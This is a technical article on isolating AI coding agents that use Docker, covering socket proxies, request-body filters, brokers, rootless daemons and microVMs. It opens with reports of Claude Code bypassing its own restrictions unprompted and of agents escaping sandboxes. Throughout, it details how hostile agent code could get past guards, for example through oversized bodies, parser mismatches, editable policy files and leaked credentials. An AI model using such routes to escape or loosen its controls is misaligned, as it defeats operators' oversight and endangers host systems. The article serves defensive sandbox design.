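Tokarev does not report a test of this version. He supports it with research by the security company Ona, in which Claude Code, without being told to, bypassed several of its own restrictions to finish a task. The takeover of OpenAI's package proxy and the escapes in AISI's tests also support it, but OpenAI's agents ran on an unusually persistent model, and AISI had told its models to escape. The evidence makes this version plausible but does not show how often an ordinary coding agent would respond to a refusal this way.

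### Host names and addresses

Proxies that control a sandbox's outgoing traffic usually apply their policy to host names. The proxy extracts the name from the request, but the program that opens the connection may extract a different one. For example, a web address can contain a user name before the host name, and a buggy parser may return one in place of the other.

When traffic is encrypted, a proxy and a web server can also read different host names for the same request. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the connection can see the name the client sends at the start, but the server may use the name inside the encrypted request to choose the site. If a permitted site and a forbidden site share the same servers, a client may be able to send the permitted name at the start and then request the forbidden site. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names. It also has to connect to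 the same network address it checked, as Tracekit Box does.

BuildKit, the part of Docker that builds images, lets administrators set rules that restrict which sources a build may use by matching a Git repository's address. According to Docker, a flaw in this matching let a crafted source bypass the rules, in one case because the full remote address did not match the source identifier. Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-93326, in Engine 29.8.2 in September 2026.

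The same release fixed CVE-2026-92543, in which a malicious DNS reply could make the daemon skip the certificate check when it contacted an image registry, or fall back to an unencrypted connection. An attacker could then obtain registry credentials or substitute a different image. This could happen even if the request contained the correct host name, because the daemon also used the DNS reply to determine how to connect.

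### Paths, archives and mounts

A file path can change its meaning between the check and its use. Suppose a guard confirms that a path leads to the project folder. Before the executor opens it, a hostile process replaces one of the directories in the path with a symbolic link to somewhere else. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The safety condition then has to include the state of the file system, s₁ during the check and s₂ during the use:

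```
for every request r:  if G(r, s₁) is in P, then E(r, s₂) is in P
```

This condition has to hold for every s₂ that the attacker can bring about after the check. A guard and an executor can violate it even if they use the same parser.

`docker cp`, which copies files into and out of containers, had several flaws of this kind. Orchestrators can use it to deliver a project to a sandbox or collect the results, and a hostile process in the container may change the paths during the copy. Docker fixed two such flaws in Engine 29.5.1, in May 2026. CVE-2026-41568 let a process in the container create files or directories anywhere on the host, and CVE-2026-42306 let it redirect a bind mount to an arbitrary location on the host.

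A third flaw in the same release, CVE-2026-41567, required no precise timing. To unpack a compressed archive, Docker looked up a separate program by name in the container's file system, then ran it as root on the host. A malicious container could therefore supply its own program under the expected name.

In November 2026 Docker fixed another flaw in `docker cp`, CVE-2026-135124. While the command copied files into a running container, a process there could make a read-only bind mount writable, and the copy operation could then change the host directory behind it. Operators who mount a repository read-only to protect it from the agent can avoid this risk by copying files only while the container is stopped.

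Stricter path handling can break legitimate uses. Docker Engine 29.7.0 included a fix for CVE-2026-17106, a vulnerability in Docker's archive library. Within a week, Docker published two more releases because 29.7.0 rejected some valid images and blocked copies to paths that pass through common symbolic links, such as the one from `/var/run` to `/run`. Operators whose builds fail after an upgrade may return to the vulnerable version, so developers should test a stricter parser with ordinary images as well as malicious ones.

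Builds give an agent another way to send complicated input to a trusted component. A Dockerfile, which describes how to build an image, can name a frontend, a program that translates the file into instructions for BuildKit. Before Engine 29.6.1, a custom frontend could send a crafted request that turned off seccomp and AppArmor for the build container, even if the user had not permitted this. Other restrictions, such as the limits on capabilities, still applied. An agent that can write a Dockerfile and start a build may be able to choose such a frontend without writing the crafted request itself.

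### Results returned from the sandbox

The orchestrator also has to read the sandbox's output. If that output is plain text, it can pass the text to the model without interpreting it as code. The text may contain a prompt injection, but reading it does not in itself run anything on the host.

Some programs need to return more complex results, such as a table of data or a trained model, so they serialize them (convert them into a sequence of bytes). Python's pickle format is convenient for this because it can reproduce many kinds of Python object. But pickle data can name functions for Python to call when it rebuilds an object. If the orchestrator loads a pickle written by hostile code, that code can choose functions to run on the host, with access to the orchestrator's keys and perhaps its Docker socket.

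A list of forbidden functions would have the same weakness as OpenClaw's list of forbidden mounts. It is safer to return results in a format that can express only text, numbers and lists.

Plain text is also dangerous if the orchestrator runs part of it as code, as the program that read AgentBench's database answers could. Text that no program runs can still cause problems, though usually less serious ones. For example, Docker's daemon reads plain text lists of users and groups from the images it runs. A malicious image could include a file that made the daemon use so much memory that the operating system might stop it. Docker fixed flaws of this kind in Engine 29.6.1 and another involving unlimited reads in 29.10.1. Code that reads files from a sandbox therefore needs a size limit even if the format cannot express commands.

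### Safer ways to read requests

A guard should refuse any request that it cannot read completely and unambiguously. Docker's fix does this for oversized bodies. Docker also tells plugin developers to deny a request if the plugin cannot evaluate it with confidence, and the daemon denies a request if the plugin returns an error. The same rule should apply to repeated names, unusual spellings and unexpected types of content.

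Unknown fields are harder to handle because Docker keeps adding to the Engine API. Version 29.8.0, for example, added an option that sets the default file permissions for a container's processes. A guard that ignores unknown fields will let new options through until someone updates it, while one that rejects them may block a harmless feature. Rejecting them is usually better for agents, since most of their requests need only a few fields.

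A guard can provide better protection if it also forwards the request. It can parse the original once, check the result and write a new request that contains only the fields it understood. The executor then never receives the attacker's version. If W(g) is the request that the guard writes for an operation g, the safety condition becomes:

```
for every operation g in P:  E(W(g)) is in P
```

The original request r no longer appears in the condition, so the guard's developers only have to consider requests that their own code can write, in which every name appears once and in its standard spelling. The attacker may still control individual values, such as a path, so the guard has to check those before copying them. An authorization plugin cannot rebuild a request this way because it can only approve or deny it, and the daemon processes an approved request in its original form.

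Developers can also simplify the data. JSON with a fixed list of fields and a size limit is easier to check than a pickle. A program that passes arguments to another program as a list avoids the errors that can occur when it joins them into one command line and the other program splits them again.

A parser for complex input, such as an archive, should have few rights. An orchestrator can unpack an archive in a separate process that has no keys, no Docker socket and no access to the host's other files. If `docker cp` had run the decompression program with only the container's rights, an attacker would have gained little by supplying a fake one. Reducing the rights of a plugin that approves requests is less useful. Even if the plugin cannot open any files, it can give an attacker control of the host by approving the wrong request, because the daemon acts on its answer.

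Developers should also test the guard and the executor together. A test program can generate many variations of a forbidden request, send them through the guard to a daemon on a disposable machine, and check whether any succeed. It should include bodies just below, at and above every size limit, along with repeated names and requests that declare no length. Such a test would have exposed both of Docker's body flaws, because it checks what the daemon does rather than what the copying function returns. Passing it would not prove that the guard and the daemon always agree.

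Developers should rerun the tests after every Engine update and store them separately from individual fixes, so that losing a fix does not also remove its test. The tests can also reveal errors in the documentation. According to an earlier version of Docker's plugin guide, plugins received text bodies as well as JSON, but the daemon forwarded only JSON. A developer who trusted the guide could have written rules for data that never reached the plugin.

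## Limiting what can be asked through the socket

If an agent needs Docker, its operator can choose among three kinds of guard for the socket. The first two are filters, which pass only some Engine API requests on to the daemon. Simple filters check only a request's method and path, so their rules cannot depend on a new container's settings, which are in the request's body. Other filters read the body too. The third kind is a broker, a service that connects to the socket itself and offers callers a few fixed operations instead of the Engine API.

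| Guard | What it examines | Can it allow a test database but refuse a container that mounts the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that filters by method and path | The type of operation and the object's name | No |
| Authorization plugin or body-aware proxy | The settings in the request as well | Yes, if its rules cover every dangerous setting |
| Broker | The name of a fixed operation and a few arguments | Yes, because it chooses the container's settings itself |

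### Filtering by method and path

Every Engine API request has an HTTP method and a path. GET requests retrieve information, and POST requests usually change something. To create a container, for example, a client sends a POST request to `/containers/create`.

Tecnativa's *Docker Socket Proxy* puts HAProxy, a general-purpose web proxy, in front of the Docker socket. The operator turns sections of the API on or off with environment variables, and the proxy answers forbidden requests with an error. LinuxServer.io's *linuxserver/socket-proxy* is a drop-in replacement. If the operator sets its `POST` variable to 0, it forwards only GET and HEAD requests. This stops a client from creating containers, which a read-only mount of the socket does not.

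The proxy also has separate switches that let a client start, stop, restart or pause existing containers even when `POST` is 0. That may be enough for an agent that only has to restart a test server set up by a person.

wollomatic's *socket-proxy* gives the operator finer control. For each method, the operator writes patterns that describe the permitted paths, so a rule can allow a client to restart one named container and no other. The proxy also checks the client's network address. Version 1.11.0, which NewReleases' *github wollomatic/socket-proxy 1.11.0* announced in January 2026, can apply a different list to each client container, based on the container's labels.

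None of these path rules help once a client is allowed to create containers. A request for a test database and a request for a container that mounts the whole host have the same method and path, and differ only in the body. wollomatic's proxy has since begun to separately restrict which host directories can be bind-mounted, which requires it to read the body.

Many tools need to create containers. Watchtower, for example, replaces running containers when a new version of their image appears. OpenSerbia's *Required Docker capabilities* tells users to set `POST` to 1 to allow this, which enables container creation along with other changes. Tecnativa's proxy can still stop Watchtower from running commands in existing containers, but an attacker who controlled Watchtower could create a container with root access to the host. Giving an agent the same settings therefore does very little to protect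 the host.

### What read-only access reveals

Read-only access can still leak secrets, such as passwords in a container's settings or log. The Engine API also has GET requests that return a container's entire file system or a single file from it, so a filter that allows every GET request for containers allows these too.

CraftedSignal's *Insufficient Access Control in docker-socket-proxy* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-78122, in Tecnativa's proxy, versions 0.5.0 and earlier. If the operator had turned on the containers section, an attacker on a neighbouring network could copy containers' file systems without logging in. The flaw's severity is rated high, at 7.4. In the same month, August 2026, LinuxServer.io added separate switches to its own proxy for copying files, exporting file systems and reading logs, all off by default.

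These switches do not remove secrets from a container's details. A proxy would have to edit the daemon's response to remove them, and few proxies offer this. Operators can avoid the problem by running the agent's test containers under a different daemon from the gateway and other services that hold credentials. If the test containers and these services have to share a daemon, the proxy should let the agent read only the details of its own containers.

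### Filters that read the request body

Docker calls its standard authorization model "all or nothing" because anyone who can reach the daemon can run any command. An authorization plugin can apply finer rules, and a proxy that reads request bodies can apply the same rules from outside the daemon.

The daemon checks HTTP requests from every client with a plugin, whichever socket or port the client used, but a proxy controls only the clients that have no other route to the daemon. If a sandbox can reach both the proxy and an open Docker port, it can bypass the proxy's rules by using the port.

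A plugin has to distinguish the agent from the administrator, who may have good reason to create a privileged container. Docker passes the plugin the name in a client's TLS certificate, but clients of the local socket present no certificate, so the plugin gets no name for them. A proxy makes the distinction easier because the operator can give each sandbox its own socket with its own rules, as js-murph's *Docker Socket Proxy* allows.

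A proxy can also change a request before forwarding it. js-murph's proxy can add, replace or delete fields. mikesir87's proxy, whose documentation Ecosyste.ms reproduces, can rewrite mount paths so that a job on a shared socket gets its own source folder instead of an empty directory. It can also limit which registries a client pulls images from.

CodesWhat's *sockguard*, a proxy that can inspect request bodies, refuses any request that no rule allows. According to its April 2026 documentation, it checked requests to create containers and blocked privileged mode, host networking and bind mounts from directories that the operator had not listed. It did not yet read the bodies of some other risky requests, such as those to build images or run commands in a container. If an operator wrote rules allowing these, the proxy rejected the configuration until the operator turned on a setting with "insecure"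 in its name. This is sensible because the operator learns of the gap before the proxy starts.

Sockguard was still pre-release software at the time. Its documentation did not mention checks on added capabilities, devices or the host's process namespace, any of which can give a container power over the host. Operators should therefore test each dangerous setting rather than assume that a proxy that inspects request bodies covers it.

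### Docker Desktop's exceptions by image and command

By default, Docker Desktop's Enhanced Container Isolation blocks containers from mounting the Docker socket. Administrators can exempt particular images, because some development tools cannot work without the socket. One is Testcontainers, which starts databases and other services for automated tests.

Docker Desktop identifies an approved image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents. It downloads the digests of approved images from their registries and compares them with the digest of the image a container uses. If someone gives a malicious image the name of an approved one, the digests differ and Docker Desktop blocks the container.

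The digest determines which files the container starts with, but not who uses the container or which command it runs. Docker's examples of approved images include `docker:cli` and `alpine`, which are both general-purpose and include a command line. An agent that can start one of them with any command it chooses can use the socket for its own purposes.

An optional setting extends the exception to images that someone builds locally from an approved one. Docker offers it for build tools that create temporary images. It is a poor fit for agents that can build images, because they could add their own program to an approved image and get access to the socket.

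Administrators can also restrict the commands that a container sends through the socket. Docker recommends a list of forbidden commands, beginning with `push` and `build`. For hostile code, a list of permitted commands is again safer, but both lists cover only commands, not their settings. Docker's example for build systems permits every `container` command, so it would not distinguish a test database from a container set up to access the host's files. Enhanced Container Isolation's other restrictions would have to protect the host from the second container.

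### A policy for one container

Suppose the agent that is fixing the web application needs a PostgreSQL database for its tests. The operator decides to allow exactly one type of create request, and puts a body-aware proxy in front of the socket to enforce these rules:

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Image | Must have the digest of the approved database image |
| Command and user | The caller cannot change the image's defaults |
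| Privileged mode | Refused |
| Namespaces | No namespaces of the host or of other containers |
| Devices | Refused, including rules that would permit access to devices later |
| Capabilities | The caller cannot add any |
| Kernel protections | The caller cannot turn off seccomp, AppArmor or Docker's protection of kernel files |
| Mounts | Only a named volume that the operator has created for this sandbox |
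| Network | Only the sandbox's own test network |
| Any other field | Refused unless it has a known, harmless default value |

The rule about commands is necessary because the database image also contains a shell. If the caller could choose the command, a fixed digest would only limit which programs were available at the start. The digest is still better than a tag such as `postgres:17`, because the image's publisher, or an agent allowed to tag images, can move a tag to another image.

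A named volume is storage that Docker manages, normally in its own directory, but whoever creates the volume can make it refer to another directory on the host. A request that mounts a volume can also include options for creating it, so the proxy has to refuse those options and accept only the volume that the operator has prepared.

The last rule cannot simply reject every field outside the table, because Docker's client includes many settings in its requests even when the user has left them at their defaults. The proxy needs a list of these fields and their harmless values. It can drop them after the check and send the daemon a new request with only the fields it needs:

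```json
{
  "Image": "postgres@sha256:<approved digest>",
  "Env": ["POSTGRES_PASSWORD=<test password>"],
  "HostConfig": {
    "NetworkMode": "agent-tests",
    "Memory": 536870912,
    "PidsLimit": 200,
    "Mounts": [
      {
        "Type": "volume",
        "Source": "agent-test-db",
        "Target": "/var/lib/postgresql/data"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The proxy has added two limits the agent did not ask for, 512 MB of memory and 200 processes. Docker's defaults apply to any setting the request leaves out. The agent can still send the database any query, and it may fill the volume or exploit a flaw in the kernel, but it cannot use this request to ask for the host's files.

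### Requests that would undo the policy

The policy protects the host only if the proxy also refuses other requests that have the same effect as a dangerous create request:

- **Running a command in an existing container** gives the caller that container's rights. If the gateway's container holds the Docker socket, the caller can then use it.
- **Copying files into or out of a container** lets the caller replace a program there or take its secrets.
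- **Starting a stopped container** restores the settings that its creator chose, which may include privileged mode.
- **Updating a container** can remove the memory and processor limits that the proxy added.
- **Building an image** runs the commands in a Dockerfile without a create request for the proxy to check.
- **Creating a volume** can give a host directory a harmless-looking name, which the caller then mounts.
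- **Connecting a container to another network** can put it within reach of services that trust their neighbours.
- **Installing a Docker plugin or creating a Swarm service** makes the daemon start new programs with settings from a different type of request. Swarm is Docker's system for running containers on several machines.

The agent also needs to make some other requests, such as those to start its database container, read the container's log and remove it. The proxy should allow these only for containers that the agent created. Sockguard can do this by adding an owner label to each new container, network and volume. It then lists only objects with that label and refuses requests for objects with another owner. The proxy has to set the label itself, because an agent that could choose the label could claim someone else's container.

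Build systems needed this kind of ownership before agents did. Buildkite, a build automation company, published a separate, older tool also called Sockguard. According to Ecosyste.ms's copy of its documentation, builds need to create containers, networks and volumes and destroy the ones they created, with access to only some host directories.

### Loop's proxy inside the agent's container

Loop is an open-source project that runs Claude Code in containers with Claude's own permission prompts turned off. The agent can use Docker, but its requests go through a small proxy in the same container. In May 2026, Loop's documentation page *Security Gate* described the design as follows.

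When the container starts, Loop runs the proxy as root and then starts the agent as an ordinary user. The proxy creates a socket at Docker's usual path, so the agent's Docker client works without changes. The host's real socket is in the container under a different name. Only root can open it, and a filter on the agent's system calls also blocks connections to it.

Each agent has its own proxy and policy, so the proxy does not have to work out which sandbox sent a request. But the real socket is inside the agent's container, and an agent that becomes root there may be able to bypass the proxy. Running the proxy in a separate container would keep the socket out of the agent's reach even then. Loop puts the proxy in the agent's container because Docker Desktop for Mac can pass Docker's own socket into a container, but not a socket that another program has created on the Mac.

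Loop allows most Docker requests by default. It rejects requests to create a container with privileged mode, a host namespace, a device, another container's volumes or any of eight powerful capabilities. It also rejects bind mounts from a list of sensitive host directories. It follows any symbolic links in a path before comparing the path with the list, and rejects the request if it cannot resolve them.

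These rules would stop many accidental or simple escapes, but they are weaker than the database policy because they list what is forbidden. According to its documentation, Loop allows building images and creating volumes by default, so an operator who wants to protect the host from hostile code has to add rules for both. Loop also skips its body rules for bodies larger than 1 MiB and applies only the path rule, which allows container creation. Loop could close this gap by refusing oversized bodies, as Docker did for its plugins.

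Operators should also keep the policy outside every directory that an agent can write to. A project can have its own Loop configuration file in its repository, and rules in that file take precedence over the operator's general ones. Loop treats the file as the operator's own, but the agent can normally write anywhere in the project, and a stranger's repository may already contain such a file. Either the agent or the stranger could therefore loosen the rules the next time the container starts, much as an agent could once change OpenClaw's sandbox settings.

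### AppSci-Bench's broker

A broker accepts no Engine API requests, so an agent cannot send it a dangerous create request. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example from November 2026. The benchmark tests whether language models can build AI agents for business tasks, such as checking invoices. The model under test writes a program and a Dockerfile, and the benchmark has to run the result in a container.

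To protect the host and the other containers in the test, the researchers did not mount the Docker socket in the agent's container. Instead, the agent writes its files to a shared directory and asks a service on the host to deploy them. The service offers only four routes, for checking its health, submitting the program, deploying it and checking the deployment's status.

When the agent asks for a deployment, the service builds the image, starts the container, checks that the program responds and returns its address. The agent chooses the files and the Dockerfile, but the service chooses the container's settings and gives it no mounts.

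Capable models could still do the work through this narrow interface. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made 126 builds in the researchers' own agent program, and none failed to deploy. This suggests that an agent that only needs to run its own program can manage without the Engine API. The builds did not test the broker's security, because the researchers did not ask the models to attack it.

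The main remaining risk is in the build, because a Dockerfile can contain any command and the service runs those commands on the host's Docker installation. Srivastava and colleagues describe the containers' mounts in detail but mention no limits on the build's network access, running time, memory or disk space. A hostile Dockerfile could therefore download more code, fill the disk or attack a flaw in the kernel or BuildKit, even though the agent never contacts the daemon.

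An operator can reduce this risk by building without a network where possible, allowing only approved base images and frontends, and limiting time and disk space. The service should also copy the agent's files before building, so that the agent cannot change them during the build, and should not follow symbolic links out of the shared directory. Running builds in a separate virtual machine would contain more of the damage.

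The finished container is a second risk, because it runs the agent's code and receives language model credentials in its environment variables. An agent could write a program that returns those credentials, then call it at the address the broker provides. A proxy that adds the credentials to requests after they leave the container would prevent this.

A broker for the PostgreSQL example could be simpler because the agent would not supply any code. It could offer one operation, "start the test database", and return an address and a temporary password. The request would contain no Docker fields, so the operator would not need to keep a list of harmless ones. The broker would still have to check any arguments it accepts, and it would remain part of the trusted computing base because it has access to the Docker socket.

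### Human approval and logs

Some requests are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. Loop requires a person's approval to run a command in an existing container or copy files into or out of it, because its proxy cannot distinguish the agent's test container from the user's own database. The request appears in Slack, Discord or Loop's desktop program, where the person can allow it once, allow it for the session or deny it.

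The prompt shows the person the settings that matter, such as the command and the user it will run as. However, Loop shortens long values, and a command may call a script whose contents the prompt does not show. If Loop cannot reach the approval service, it refuses the request.

When Loop saves a decision, it replaces container IDs with a wildcard to avoid repeated prompts. If a person approves a command in one container for the session, Loop will probably also allow later commands in other containers until the agent's container stops. When a person approves a command, Loop should save the target container and the command itself as part of the approval.

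People also approve requests carelessly if they see too many. Loop limits each container to 60 approval requests a minute and 500 in total, but these limits do more to protect the approval service than to prevent user fatigue. Approval works best for a few unusual requests after fixed rules have handled the rest. People who see a request for a privileged container every day will probably stop reading it, so the proxy should refuse such requests outright.

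A log can show what an agent did and which rules are too strict. Sockguard records each request's method, path and client, the decision and the rule behind it. For a request to create a container, an investigator also needs the image digest, the mounts and any special rights, because all such requests use the same path. The log should leave out the values of environment variables because they may contain passwords.

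By default, Loop records refusals and human decisions but not the requests its rules allow. This keeps the log short, but Loop allows most Docker requests, so an investigator may find no trace of a request that caused damage. Operators can turn on a fuller log. Loop also makes the log directory visible in the agent's container and does not send copies to a central service, so an attacker who became root in the container might be able to alter the record. Operators should copy each entry promptly to a machine the sandbox cannot reach.

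### Compatibility and upkeep

Stricter guards break more tools. Testcontainers and Docker Compose use many parts of the Engine API, so they will fail behind a proxy that allows only one database request. They do not work with a broker at all unless its developers write an adapter. When a request is refused, the agent may spend time looking for a way around the refusal, so its instructions should list the available operations.

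Filters also need maintenance even when their rules stay the same. LinuxServer.io replaced HAProxy with another web proxy, nginx, the day after its first release in April 2024 because of problems with long-lived connections. It switched back a year later because HAProxy handled interactive commands in containers better. Docker advises administrators to test their socket exceptions after every Docker Desktop update. If a publisher updates an approved image, Docker Desktop may block the old copy until the user deletes it and downloads the new one.

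A proxy that forbids a list of settings needs the most maintenance, because someone has to check every new Docker option and perhaps add a rule for it. A broker needs the fewest changes when Docker adds options, but its developers have to write code for each new operation that agents need.

One way to choose which API calls to allow is to record those the agent's tools make during ordinary work on a disposable machine. wollomatic's proxy can show these calls. Such an analysis can lead to a proxy like Nextcloud's *Docker Socket Proxy*, which by default permits only the API calls that Nextcloud's software for installing apps needs. That software has to create containers, and with a general-purpose proxy its users would have to enable images, containers and POST requests.

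If the recorded requests only read information, a method-and-path proxy is enough, provided the readable containers hold no secrets. If the agent creates a few predictable containers, a broker protects better and takes a moderate amount of work. A project that needs most of Docker Compose is the hardest case. A body-aware proxy would have to allow so many combinations of settings that a reviewer could hardly check them all, and a separate daemon in a virtual machine would probably take less work to maintain.

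## Limiting what the daemon behind the socket can do

An operator can also leave the agent's Docker requests unfiltered and connect the agent's socket to a daemon that controls little of value. Docker Compose and Testcontainers then work much as they do for a human developer, and nobody has to maintain rules for every setting in the Engine API. The operator should assume that hostile code will send any request the daemon accepts, and work out what that code could reach.

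### User-namespace remapping

The smallest change is to turn on user namespaces for the ordinary daemon. Root in a container then becomes an unprivileged user on the host, so a process that breaks out of the container has no special rights there. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* gives an example in which user 0 in the container is user 231072 on the host, an ID that belongs to no real account.

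The daemon still runs as root, however, and a caller can turn remapping off for a single container with one setting in the create request. Docker allows this because some containers, such as privileged ones, don't work with remapping. Hostile code with full access to the socket can therefore create a container without remapping, mount the host's file system in it and act as root on the host.

Remapping is more useful behind a filter that blocks requests to opt out of it. A remapped container cannot be privileged or share the host's process or network namespace, so blocking the opt-out also blocks those dangerous settings. The filter would still have to restrict mounts, because a remapped container can read any host file that all users can read. Datadog's *Containers should not share the host's user namespaces* describes a check for existing containers that have opted out. Finding one may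 reveal a gap in the filter.

Remapping also causes practical problems. Docker keeps the remapped images and containers in a separate directory, so existing ones seem to disappear when remapping is turned on, and Docker recommends starting with a new installation. An agent may be unable to write to a mounted project folder until someone changes the files' ownership.

Docker Desktop's Enhanced Container Isolation ignores the opt-out. It also gives each container its own range of user IDs and stops containers from mounting the daemon's configuration files, according to Docker's *Key features and benefits*. Even so, the feature blocks socket mounts by default because control of the daemon would break the isolation. A container can still mount any folder the user shares with Docker Desktop, which may be the whole home directory.

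### Why a stronger runtime does not protect the host's socket

Some operators replace runc, the program that normally creates containers, with a runtime that isolates them better. gVisor handles most of a container's system calls in its own program, so hostile code has to defeat that program before it can attack the host's kernel. Kata Containers runs containers in small virtual machines. Both protect well against flaws in the host's kernel.

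A sandboxed runtime such as gVisor does not help if the operator passes the host's Docker socket into the agent's container. The agent can use the socket to have the host's Docker daemon create a second container with the host's files mounted, without breaking out of the runtime. The create request sets the runtime, so the agent can choose runc even if the operator has made gVisor the default.

A mounted socket may not work in these runtimes without extra configuration, because the daemon listens under a different kernel. But an operator who wants the agent to use Docker would forward its requests to the host's daemon, and the agent would again control that daemon.

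gVisor can also be slow. Anthropic estimates that it adds almost nothing to pure computation, makes simple system calls about twice as slow, and can make work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages and running tests both open many small files, so a coding agent may notice the difference.

### Rootless Docker

In rootless mode, the daemon and its containers run as an ordinary user. Docker's *Rootless mode* explains that they share a user namespace, and that only two small helper programs, which set up the mapping of user IDs, need extra privileges. The daemon does not have root on the host, so no setting in a request can make it grant that access.

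In an early test, raesene (2020, *rootless docker*) asked a rootless daemon for a privileged container with the host's namespaces and its whole file system. The request failed because rootless containers could not share the host's process or inter-process communication namespaces. Without those two settings, raesene got a root shell and what looked like the host's files, but new files in `/etc` did not appear on the real host, probably because the daemon has its own view of the file system.

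A caller still gets the access of the user who runs the daemon. mvysny argues in *The docker group is root* that this gives a malicious program nothing new, because it already had that access. That is true of a program that runs directly in the user's account, but not of an agent in a container, which can read the user's SSH keys or browser data only through the socket.

The rootless daemon should therefore have its own account that holds no keys or personal files. Akihiro Suda, who developed rootless mode, explained in a talk reported by Packt Hub that an attacker who breaks in still could not read other users' files or hide malware in the kernel or firmware. A separate account for each sandbox would also keep one agent away from another's containers.

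Containers under a rootless daemon still share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could give an attacker root. But rootless mode reduces the damage from flaws in Docker's own software. In November 2025, for example, Docker fixed three flaws in runc that allowed a full breakout from a container. An attacker who exploited them under a rootless daemon should have gained only an ordinary user's rights.

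Since Docker Engine 29.5, a rootless container set to use the host's network gets the host's real network namespace, according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*. Earlier versions gave it a separate one. *Troubleshooting* suggests using the host's network to speed up slow connections but warns that this may be undesirable for security. Hostile code with access to the socket can start such a container to contact services that accept only local connections, such as a database without a password.

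Rootless mode has other costs:

- Network traffic normally passes through software outside the kernel, which is slower.
- AppArmor, checkpoints and overlay networks (which connect containers on several machines) do not work.
- Containers cannot use port numbers below 1024 on the host without extra configuration.
- Limits on memory, processor time and processes require version 2 of control groups and systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. Docker's *Tips* warns that the daemon otherwise ignores these limits.

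A hostile caller can leave the limits out of its requests, so the operator should set them for the whole account the daemon runs under. Tenable's *2.1 Run the Docker daemon as a non-root user, if possible*, a benchmark rule, recommends rootless mode but notes that its network and resource limitations may make it unsuitable for some systems.

Two mistakes can undo the protection. An administrator may install rootless Docker but leave the ordinary daemon running, so an agent that reaches the old socket can still become root. Or an operator may run the rootless daemon inside a container managed by an ordinary daemon. Docker says that the outer container must be privileged, as with ordinary Docker-in-Docker.

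### A rootless Podman design

Podman is a container tool that works much like Docker but does not need a central daemon. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, uses it in rootless mode for agents that need the computer's graphics processor. The container has these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| User | A separate account, with user IDs mapped by a user namespace |
| Root file system | Read-only |
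| Capabilities | None |
| Gaining new privileges | Forbidden |
| Processes | At most 200 |
| Memory and processor time | Fixed limits |
| Graphics processor | Access for the session only |
| Network | One proxy with a list of approved domains |

The host's firewall identifies the agent's traffic by its user ID and blocks it from reaching private network addresses other than the proxy's. This rule is outside the container, so the agent cannot remove it by changing its own network settings.

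Winninger considers this container a weaker boundary than a virtual machine and uses it only because giving a virtual machine access to the graphics processor would be too much trouble. A flaw in the processor's driver could still let the agent escape. The design is an unverified prototype, and Winninger thinks NVIDIA's OpenShell, a more mature sandbox, may be a better choice.

### A separate machine for the daemon

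The daemon can also run on another computer or in a virtual machine. Docker's client can connect to it over SSH or an encrypted network port, so the agent can keep using its normal commands. Full control of the socket then gives the agent root on that machine and access to anything the machine can reach.

A machine that seems empty can still be valuable to an attacker, because it may have a cloud role that can read company data or access to other servers on the internal network. The operator should remove such roles and restrict the machine's traffic with a firewall outside it, since an attacker with root could change a firewall inside. If several agents share the machine, each can control the others' containers, so agents that must be isolated from one another need separate machines.

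A remote daemon is less convenient for development. Bind mounts refer to files on the daemon's machine, so the agent has to copy the project there. Test servers also publish their ports on that machine, and some tools will look for them on the wrong machine.

A virtual machine on the developer's computer makes a second computer unnecessary, but its protection depends on the hypervisor and on which host folders it can access. For instance, Trend Micro's *Cracking the Isolation* describes ways an attacker with access to a daemon exposed on a network port can escape Docker Desktop's virtual machine on Windows.

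In July 2026 the company Accomplish AI reported that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, ran in a virtual machine with write access to the Mac's whole file system. An agent that became root in the virtual machine could read and change the user's files outside the folder the user had connected. Accomplish AI called the flaw SharedRoot. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report as informative and did not issue a fix. Cowork's latest version avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who run it locally are still exposed.

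Winninger's virtual machine receives much less. Each session starts from a fixed base image and writes its changes to a temporary layer. The virtual machine can read the host's repository but not write to it, and the agent works on a clone. At the end of each day the developer fetches the agent's branches by hand and decides which to merge. The host's firewall lets the virtual machine reach the proxy that the container also uses, and little else.

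### A microVM with a private daemon

Docker Sandboxes put the agent and its daemon together in one microVM. The agent can become root there and has full control of the daemon. An article published by Docker endorses this design. Control of the private daemon gives an attacker nothing that root in the microVM does not already give, and the hypervisor isolates the microVM from the host.

The agent can therefore safely do some things that would be dangerous with the host's daemon. Docker (2026) demonstrated this with GitHub Agentic Workflows, which added Docker Sandboxes as an option in July 2026. An agent had to find and fix a bug in a small Java program. The program's test script mounted the Docker socket in a container, and Testcontainers used the socket to start a PostgreSQL database. Both containers ran under the microVM's private daemon, so the mounted socket gave no access to the daemon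 on the GitHub runner.

The agent found the bug, fixed it and opened a draft pull request in 11 minutes and 16 seconds. This single run by the vendor shows that ordinary container tools work inside the microVM, but not how much time the microVM added. Docker claimed "near-instant starts" in an earlier article on the design but gave no figures. Anthropic says that Firecracker, a microVM program for Linux servers, can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Starting a Docker daemon and downloading images inside that machine would take longer.

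Each sandbox keeps its own images, so two sandboxes that use the same database image must each download and store it. Deleting a sandbox also deletes its images. Some machines cannot run microVMs. A Linux computer needs KVM, the kernel's support for virtual machines, and operators who rent cloud servers have to check that the provider makes it available.

A microVM is also only as secure as its hypervisor and the code that emulates its hardware devices. Anthropic points out that, for this reason, virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor. Airlock assumes the hypervisor is hostile and needs special hardware to avoid depending on it.

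### What still connects a Docker sandbox to the host

The microVM's boundary has several deliberate openings, and hostile code can use each of them without defeating the hypervisor.

The workspace is usually the largest thing the host shares with a sandbox. Docker offers three arrangements. With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's own project folder. In clone mode, it can read the repository but changes only a private copy. A sandbox can also have no workspace from the host at all. `sbx run`, the command most users run, shares the current directory with write access by default, so a user who starts it in the home directory shares far more than one project.

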